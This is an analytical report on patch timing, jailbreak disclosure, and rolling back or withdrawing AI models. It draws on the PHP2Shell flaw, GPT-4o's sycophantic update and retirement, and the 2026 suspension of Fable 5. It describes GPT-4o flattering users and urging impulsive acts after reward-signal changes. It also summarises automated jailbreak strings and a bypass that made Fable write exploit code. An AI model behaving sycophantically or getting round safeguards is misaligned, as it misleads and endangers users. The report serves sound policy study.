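The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure". *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to a debt that PHP was now repaying with interest. In the patching formula's terms, everyone on the team could see the harm a bad patch could do, while p_breach seemed close to zero. One of PHP's own developers had noticed the problem, so the team apparently had no outside reporter pressing it to meet a deadline.

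AI tools then changed the chance of a break-in. Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme for open-source software, and on 11 August it reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. On 24 August, Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported more ways to attack. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz used both that model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif used only generally available models, though it thought its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more. If three teams could find the problem within two weeks, an attacker with similar tools might soon find it too.

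The foundation made the fix its top priority. The embargo lasted 71 days, from Calif's report to the public patch. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that during the embargo, the organisers tried to get patches to the largest hosting companies before the public release.

### The leak and the shutdowns

PHP planned to release security patches on 22 October. Around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' two CVE numbers began circulating online with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). PHP then moved the release to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes PHP's public notice, which asked users to prepare but didn't describe the flaws or name the affected versions. PHP reserved the right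 to release the patches even earlier if details became public or attacks began.

Someone outside the embargo seems to have already known about the flaw. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes Amazon's finding that one of its decoy servers, set up to attract attackers, received an attempt to exploit the flaw on 17 October. Amazon couldn't tell how the sender had learned of it. Another set of decoys received a suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). From 02:00 UTC on 21 October, Amazon saw several versions of attack code. The PHP Foundation had found no working attack code when it released the patches.

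Administrators now had a warning but no patch. The cybersecurity agencies CERT-EU and Britain's NCSC advised organisations to take systems offline, and government agencies and news organisations, among others, did so or took other steps. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the closures were precautions and did not show that anyone had broken into the sites. Others changed settings, a stopgap suggested by a software developer. When someone asked whether one such change would be enough, Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP developer who knew the details, replied that only the patch would help. A fuller explanation could have helped attackers.

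Beattie and colleagues left shutdowns out of their model because they reasoned that a site able to do without a service probably shouldn't be running it. A short closure can still be sensible. Suppose a break-in would do a site 2,000 times as much harm as an hour offline. Closing for the 16 hours between the request on OffSeq's decoys and the patch was worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during those hours exceeded 0.8%. A chance that high was a plausible estimate at the time for a site with private records on a server that no one had patched early, but a site with only public pages had much less to protect.

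Sites shut down mostly because users heard about the danger a day before the patch was ready, when closing was all they could do about it. If the flaw had stayed secret until the patch was ready, most sites could have installed it without closing for long. The two-year delay contributed only indirectly, by leaving the flaw unfixed until AI tools had made it easier to exploit.

### What attackers did with the flaw

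*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. That resembles the spike Arora and colleagues found when a patch revealed an unknown flaw, although here attackers already knew from the leak where to look. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on the company's sensors between 21 and 28 October. Only two succeeded against GreyNoise's deliberately vulnerable machines, both from the same address on 28 October.

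This gap between attempts and successes explains some contradictory headlines. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reported large-scale evidence of exploitation. Days later, SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. According to one explanation that Tsai relays, an attack needs several requests to reach the same slot on a server. Other visitors' requests get in the way on a busy site, but a quiet test machine has no other visitors.

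On 25 October, researchers at the security company Dream found traces of a campaign in which an attacker had taken full control of 25 real servers, some in a network affiliated with the US government. The suspected attacker was linked to China and had combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Decoys reveal little about careful attackers like this one, who choose their targets.

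Commentators disagree about how well the response went. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, praises the early cooperation but thinks the process broke down at the decisive moment. Whittaker thinks the embargo largely held and probably prevented many break-ins, helped by the difficulty of the attack. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims doesn't settle whether it had, because the patches and shutdowns reduced the number of machines attackers could reach.

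Patching late was almost certainly better than inaction. At least three research teams and apparently one attacker knew of the flaw before the patch came out, so silence would not have kept it secret for long. A fix in 2024 would probably have been better still. Nobody had a working attack then, and working one out from the patch would have been harder, with weaker tools available to attackers.

The delay was more harmful because of the range of PHP versions still in use. According to OffSeq, the flaws affected versions 5.4.0 to 8.5.11. PHP no longer regularly updates versions 8.1 and earlier, although its security team prepared limited fixes for three of them. Owners of sites running still older versions have to upgrade, find someone else's fix or remain exposed. In the table's terms, u may stay high for these sites long after the large hosting companies have finished patching.

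The patches were also incomplete. Two days after their release, someone disclosed a related flaw, and PHP did not announce a fix until four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The 19 November release fixed seven critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

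An administrator who followed the old advice to wait 30 days would have received the corrected version the first time, but would have gone four weeks without any protection while attackers made hundreds of thousands of attempts. An incomplete patch usually leaves a machine no worse off than no patch at all, so the risk of getting one is a weak reason to wait. The risk that a patch will crash the machine is a better reason.

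### Published jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to give help it would normally refuse. Someone who finds one must decide whether to publish it, much like someone who finds a software flaw. Publishing it puts pressure on the developer and informs other researchers, but it also gives everyone a prompt they can copy. Using the prompt often takes no technical skill, so attacks may increase faster than after the disclosure of a software flaw.

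The developer of a hosted model can usually fix the problem for all users at once. It can block the prompt with a filter, perhaps within hours, or train the model to refuse, which takes longer. Users don't have to install anything, so u can fall to almost zero on the day of the fix. Attackers can't compare the old and new versions line by line, though they can retry the prompt to see whether it still works. A researcher who reports the jailbreak privately and publishes after the fix therefore avoids most of the danger.

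However, the fix may be narrow, since a filter that recognises one prompt can miss a reworded version. If the jailbreak depends on a general technique, publishing the technique could help attackers find variants even after the developer blocks the original. The researcher can describe the weakness and the kind of fix it needs while withholding working prompts. How long to withhold them should depend on what the jailbreak makes possible, and a shared severity scale would make that easier to judge.

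Warning ordinary users before the fix has little benefit, because they can't repair the model and the likely victims may not be users. But companies that build products on the model can add their own filters or temporarily switch off a risky function, much as an administrator can use a workaround, so a private notice to them makes sense even if the developer needs more time.

Some jailbreaks also work on other developers' models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open-weight models to search automatically for strings of text that defeated the safeguards. They then added the same strings to requests for other models, including the ones behind ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The success rate varied greatly between models. They shared preliminary results with the companies before publishing. Their figures are weak evidence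 about current models, but a researcher should still test a new jailbreak on several models and tell each affected developer before the first one announces a fix, because that announcement could expose the other developers' customers.

Someone who wants to misuse a downloaded copy of a model won't install a safer version. For such copies, u stays close to 1 indefinitely, so keeping a new jailbreak secret may protect the public for longer than it would with a hosted model. This advantage is limited because an owner who removes the safeguards doesn't need a jailbreak.

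Once people are sharing a jailbreak in public forums, the developer also gains little by keeping quiet about it, and companies that build on the model lose time they could use to protect themselves. A developer that learns of the jailbreak late should check whether it is already in use before asking a researcher to accept a long embargo.

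## Rolling back a model that people have come to rely on

A filter that blocks a jailbreak barely affects ordinary users, but replacing a whole model can take away something they use every day. The longer they have had it, the more they usually lose. In the break-even formula, growing reliance raises the one-off loss from a rollback or withdrawal, S(t), and also raises the ongoing loss, c(s), if people never find an equally good substitute.

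GPT-4o is an unusually well-documented case because OpenAI withdrew the model, or a version of it, three times in ten months. It rolled back an update in April 2025, removed the model in August 2025 and then restored it, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### How reliance grows

Some of the reliance is habit. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes people who had learned GPT-4o's quirks, worked out which prompts suited it and arranged their work around the results. One used the model as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". A better model doesn't immediately make up for such a loss, because users have to learn its quirks too.

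Emotional attachment also takes time to form. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a study that followed 25 chatbot users for 12 weeks and found that their relationships with the chatbots generally formed gradually. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) includes a post by a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot over more than a year. After an update made the chatbot more distant, the user felt rejected and gave it up.

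Companies depend on a specific, dated version of a model. Their software sends requests to it through an API, a connection between programs, and they test their prompts against that version. Some also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. OpenAI advises companies to compare the two models' outputs, speed and cost on typical requests before switching. That can take an afternoon for a company with one small tool, but will take much longer for one that has added the model to 50 products.

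Fine-tuned versions of a model shut down when the model does. The last general-purpose GPT-4o versions in the API will end on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform eight days earlier. A customer who hasn't trained a replacement by then will have to manage without one or go elsewhere. OpenAI announced the January shutdown three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. The policy allows shorter notice when safety requires it, so customers can't count on the full period in an emergency.

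### The update that OpenAI reversed in days

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The updated model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the formal tests and a small trial with users looked good, so OpenAI released it.

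By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was therefore complete about five days after OpenAI first released the update.

Users lost little because the rollback returned them to a model they had been using the week before, though it removed some intended improvements, including better handling of science and mathematics problems. OpenAI reversed another update just as early that June. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it rolled back a new version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, after less than a week because automated monitoring had flagged more of its content.

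### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period and that old GPT-4o chats would open in GPT-5. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* reported that it reappeared that weekend behind a setting for older models. By 12 August all paying customers had it in their menu by default. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

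OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, announcing on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Later in 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3.

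| Step | How long people had had it | Notice | What the step undid | What users lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback, April 2025 | Up to 5 days | None | A flattering update | A few intended improvements |
| Removal, August 2025 | 451 days | None | Access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT | The model, for a few days if they paid and for good if they didn't |
| Retirement, February 2026 | 641 days since launch | 15 days | The return of August 2025 | The model in ChatGPT, though not yet in the API |

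The pattern fits the idea that reliance makes a response more disruptive, but this is an uncontrolled comparison of three events that differed in more than timing. People got a familiar model back in April, but an unfamiliar one replaced it in August. By February the newer models had improved, and people who wanted to keep GPT-4o had spent six months organising.

The total loss may even have shrunk between August and February. It depends on how many people rely on the model as well as on how much each of them would lose, and most users had moved on by February. Those who remained were probably the most attached, and there were still many of them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 0.1% of that would be half a million people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among those who could select it, because OpenAI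 had restored it only for paying customers.

### What users wrote and said

Lai's study covers the first wave of protest, using 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o that 381 accounts published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories.

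The way OpenAI removed the model seems to have mattered too. Of the 31 posts that described the change in terms such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. These posts were not clearly more likely to express grief. Lai treats these findings as associations, and 31 posts is a small number. Still, the findings suggest that notice and a choice of models could reduce anger about unfair treatment without doing much for people who feel they are losing a friend.

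Users protested in February despite advance notice. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, and posting peaked around the retirement. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts by subject, reason and demand. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. In posts with a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility slightly more often than they wanted access to the model.

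These percentages are provisional. Wu had checked the sorting of reasons on only 200 posts, using five AI models and one human researcher, and agreement was moderate to good for the main categories. Wu had not yet done the same checks for subjects and demands. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, roughly 1% of the half a million people estimated above, with an average of about ten posts per account.

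For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 adults in November 2025 who regularly used AI companions, recruited from Reddit communities on the subject. One described the August change as having a companion "ripped out of my arms". Another acknowledged being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and found GPT-5 cold. Some others said they would move to a different service if they lost theirs. Because the participants came from communities of committed users, the interviews can't show how common such dependence is.

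None of these studies measured anyone's health before and after they lost GPT-4o. People may exaggerate their distress in posts to persuade OpenAI, or they may hide it. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that people who expect ridicule for grieving over a machine may play down their grief, which then goes unrecorded. That concern is realistic, since one person Eom and colleagues interviewed had received death threats after posting about a companion. The number of posts could therefore overstate or understate the harm.

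### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations, each with ten user messages, about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran every script five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies, and an automated system rated each reply from 1 to 10 on six scales.

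| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but those on the other two scales were not. In a script where a 17-year-old describes self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. When the user had panic attacks, GPT-4o was better at avoiding unsafe advice, scoring 9.68 against 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. A person who moved from one model to the other would have gained protection in some situations and lost it in others.

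The protesters could still be right about their own experience, despite the test's results. Keeman founded the company that makes the rating system, and human experts had not yet checked its scores. The test used GPT-5-mini, but most people had moved to GPT-5.2 by the time of the retirement. More importantly, the test rated new, scripted conversations with no shared past, so it couldn't detect the change described by people who felt that a companion's character had disappeared with GPT-4o.

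Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so users remembered a few exceptionally perceptive ones. This explanation is speculative. O4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's, but it never gained such a following. They attribute this to o4-mini being aimed at developers rather than people looking for conversation.

### Replika and Character.AI

In an earlier case, the maker of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, abruptly removed its erotic roleplay in 2023. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) uses the removal, which the researchers did not control, as a natural experiment for a non-clinical before-and-after comparison. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), the main result was that the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%.

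The increase was fivefold, but more than 99% of posts were still about something else. It also measures what people discussed on a forum, not how many became ill. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika users expressed more sadness and loss than ChatGPT users did after the move to GPT-5. In both groups, signs of poor mental health were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. A developer that looked only at the average user would miss this smaller group.

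People also reacted differently to similar changes. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined posts in which some users looked for a technical fix, some grieved as they would for a person, and others left. Their reactions depended largely on whether they thought the company had altered their companion or was only preventing it from speaking freely.

Character.AI took a more gradual approach in late 2025, reducing under-18s' open-ended chat in steps before ending it. The company acted after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. This approach resembles tapering a drug that has discontinuation effects. A gradual limit gives teenagers time to find other company and parents time to notice a problem. But as with the gentler removal in the worked example, the danger continues during the phase-in, which is a serious drawback when the alleged harm is suicide.

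The GPT-4o and Replika studies didn't follow these teenagers, so they can't show whether the gradual limits spared them distress. A useful study would compare the teenagers' use of crisis services before, during and after the phase-in with that of people who lost a companion overnight. It would also have to measure how many teenagers moved to another chatbot, because the phase-in would not be a success if they moved calmly to a more dangerous one.

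### What an older version brings back

A rollback restores the earlier version's faults along with its strengths. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update. The rollback therefore returned people to a model that was less flattering, but not necessarily free of sycophancy.

The longer a developer waits to roll back a model, the more fixes the older version lacks. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of GPT-5, to recognise distress better. If it had later found another fault and returned to the September version, it would have lost that fix. A developer can sometimes avoid this by adding the newer safeguards to the old model, but it then has to test a combination that nobody has used before.

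Bringing GPT-4o back in August 2025 had a similar effect. If Keeman and Keeman's scores are right, OpenAI restored a model that was worse at recognising a crisis to people who included some of its most attached users. In September, OpenAI announced a partial remedy. ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations, in which a missed crisis would be most dangerous, to a newer model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Subscribers could keep using the old model for most purposes.

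Some users disliked this remedy too. One person, who had filed a disability complaint against OpenAI, told Eom and colleagues that the switch came with an obvious change of tone and felt "like a punishment". This reaction is a reason to make the change of model less jarring, because a person in distress who feels punished for mentioning it may not mention it next time. It doesn't show that the rerouting did more harm than good.

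### Advice and code that stay in use

Rolling back a model doesn't retract the advice it has already given. Someone who left a job on 26 April because ChatGPT had encouraged the impulse was still without that job on 29 April. The part of that harm already done has no bearing on whether to roll back. But someone who had received the same advice and not yet acted on it could still come to harm, and the rollback alone wouldn't warn them. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users had little reason to suspect the advice they received that weekend.

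Text left by a faulty version can also influence the model that replaces it, because a chatbot may read earlier messages or saved notes about the user before it answers. OpenAI found that such memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. If someone continues a conversation that began with the faulty version, the restored model may build on the earlier flattery.

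Code can remain in use for years. Suppose a coding model adds the same security flaw to 1,000 programs a week, and people would use it for a year if it weren't rolled back. A rollback after four weeks prevents 92% of the flawed programs. After 26 weeks it prevents half of them, and after 48 weeks only 8%. The rollback at 48 weeks is still worthwhile if it does less harm than the last 4,000 flawed programs would, but the 48,000 already written need separate repairs.

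An advisory helps more than a rollback when programs already contain code written by the faulty model. It should give the dates when the faulty version was in use and describe the flaw precisely enough for people to search for it. A company that has recorded which model wrote which code can check the affected parts first. Decisions are harder to trace, because an employee who asked a chatbot whether to reject a loan application may have recorded only the rejection.

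### When the attachment may be the danger

Reliance can also be an argument for removing a model. Wu recounts that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a similar argument, that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem because the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. If that is right, removal would become more necessary and more painful the longer it was delayed.

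Some evidence supports this. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In Eom and colleagues' study, an interviewee who generally favoured AI considered AI companions addictive and predicted catastrophic emotional consequences for many people if a model shut down.

But protest alone is weak evidence of harm. People also campaign to keep things that are good for them, and some of those who posted in August 2025 had lost a tool they needed for work. Other retirements have also drawn complaints. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users called the change painful and the replacement inferior when OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6 in November 2026. If retiring most popular models provokes this reaction, it can't identify the dangerous ones.

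The disagreement is partly about how the rate of harm from continued use compares with the rate from abrupt removal. Suppose that a month of continued use seriously harms two in every 1,000 attached users, and that abrupt removal harms ten in every 1,000 once. Removal then does less harm if people would otherwise use the model for more than five months. This threshold doesn't depend on how many people are attached, so growth in their number increases the total harm at stake without weakening the case for removal. If their attachment deepens until removal would harm 30 in every 1,000, removal is better only if more than 15 months of use remain. If the monthly harm also triples, the threshold returns to five months.

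The studies of GPT-4o didn't measure either rate. They also didn't establish how many people would form the same attachment to another chatbot. If many would, removing the model would cause distress and prevent little harm. Wu found that only about 2% of the posts were mainly about alternatives, but people who had already settled on another service had less reason to keep posting.

A developer that suspects attachment is dangerous can first close the model to new users, which keeps more people from becoming attached without taking the model away from existing users. It can then reroute the riskiest conversations and set a retirement date that gives people more than 15 days to prepare. OpenAI already offers its business customers something similar. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period in which they can turn on selected older models while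 they adapt their work.

量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported in October that users were still campaigning to save GPT-4o eight months after its retirement. One supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, without the training data or methods, so that people could run it themselves. Users could then keep the model permanently, but OpenAI could no longer reroute a conversation with someone in crisis or withdraw the model if it proved more harmful than anyone had realised.

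## When withdrawing a model no longer removes the danger

Withdrawing a model can fail to remove the danger even if nobody has downloaded a copy. A rival's model may be able to do the same harm, or people may already hold the dangerous output, such as a list of unpatched software flaws. In all these cases, customers still lose the product.

### How much a withdrawal prevents

In the break-even formula, r is the share of the remaining harm that a withdrawal prevents. It depends on what people who misuse the model do afterward. Let q be the share of them who switch to a substitute, and let s be the share of the harm they can still do with it. Then r = 1 − q × s. The values in the table are invented.

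| Who misuses the model | Share who switch (q) | Harm they can still do (s) | Harm prevented (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined attackers with an equal substitute | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Determined attackers with a much weaker substitute | 90% | 30% | 73% |
| Casual users with an equal substitute | 30% | 100% | 70% |

Delay tends to raise s, because rivals catch up. Suppose a model is six months ahead of all others, and attackers use its unique abilities for 30 attacks a month. Withdrawing it at release prevents 180 attacks, but withdrawing it after five months prevents only 30. If the shutdown does as much harm as 60 attacks, withdrawal stops being worthwhile after four months, even though the model is still as dangerous as it was at launch.

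Customers can also switch to a substitute, which reduces their losses. But a bank may need weeks to approve a new supplier and retest its prompts, while a criminal only has to open another account. Many customers will also have used the model for work unrelated to the danger.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

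Officials were already uneasy before Fable came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had agreed with the government on 111 organisations that could use an earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The article also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the release.

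Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a White House call about something else, then described it to the Treasury Secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

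Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or take the model down, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that there had been no refusal, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

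At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked at Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again without a licence. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were on the list, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored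 access on 1 July, after the public had been without Fable for about 18 days.

### Whether the bypass gave attackers anything new

The value of the suspension depends mainly on what other models could do. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including the earlier Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. If those results are right, s was close to 1 for this technique, and taking Fable offline prevented almost none of the harm the technique could do.

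Anthropic had a strong financial interest in that conclusion, since investors had just valued it at $965 billion and it had filed to list its shares. Its post doesn't include how many attempts each model needed, although a model that finds a flaw on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that needs fifty. The comparison also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. With the same bypass, Fable might have found other flaws that weaker models would miss.

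Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked questions that defenders ordinarily ask. Hers is a second opinion from an expert outside Anthropic, though the company had supplied the report.

Many others in the industry agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June and more than 125 two days later (Nusca, 2026, *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House*). The signatories, among them executives from Adobe, Zoom and Google, argued that existing models could reproduce the behaviour that had alarmed officials, and complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

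These two arguments conflict, because defenders lose little if other models are just as good. Stamos partly resolved this in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that Fable and other models could produce a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is exploitable, but only the Mythos models could turn such proofs into fully autonomous attacks. If he is right, the public could still get Fable's disputed ability from other models, but the vetted organisations had no substitute for Mythos, even though they were the users least likely to misuse it.

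Officials, however, told Fox Business that the bypass opened up Mythos's full hacking ability, and one told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none reached Mythos's level. If they were right, the second row of the table applies, and withdrawal could have prevented most of the harm. Testers could settle much of this by checking whether Fable, with the bypass, can do anything dangerous that GPT-5.5 cannot.

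To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, someone using the technique could still get much the same help. On Anthropic's own evidence, the classifier inconveniences programmers to stop something that was barely dangerous. It makes more sense if the technique might have been a first step towards a worse bypass.

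### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter of 12 June warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible, and expresses doubt that letting someone query a model counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the legal case in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judging the authority plausible but the facts unclear.

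The order may also have been a response to suspicions that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* made this connection based on one unnamed source, and Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned these suspicions when they discussed the bypass.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee. He denied that it was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no results from that evaluation. Kessler said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old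 and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A strong safeguard can still have a dangerous gap, so this doesn't refute the government, but it makes the missing results more important.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, separates two principles that officials might have been applying. The first is to restrict a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do, and the second is to restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. Hoefer defends the second on the grounds that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late to matter. But this defence has little force if the ability has already spread through other models.

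### What a slower order would have gained and risked

The suspension came three days after release, so it is weak evidence about the effects of delay. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable in that time. If other models could already do the same things, withdrawing Fable on 9 June would have prevented as little harm as withdrawing it on 12 June. The case is better evidence about haste, since the government issued an order with worldwide effect before anyone had publicly established what capabilities the bypass added.

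Government testers might have answered that question with a short check. Anthropic had compared the abilities described in the report with those of GPT-5.5 by the evening of 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the testers could probably have repeated the comparison within days.

Whether to check first depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the bypass really gives attackers something new, H the harm it then does each day it stays open, and D the harm done by each day without the models. Suppose the check takes three days and a needless suspension lasts 18. Checking first does less harm than suspending at once if:

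3 × p × H < 18 × (1 − p) × D

If p is 10%, checking first is better unless a day with the bypass open is more than 54 times as bad as a day without the models. If p is 50%, that threshold falls to six times. For a tool that might help foreign intelligence services break into banks, an official could reasonably believe the ratio was higher than both thresholds.

The government could also have suspended the models for only the three days of the check. The thresholds would then have fallen to nine at a 10% chance and one at a 50% chance, which would have made an immediate suspension far easier to justify. But neither Anthropic nor the press reported an end date in the directive, and an official told Axios on the first evening that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own systems.

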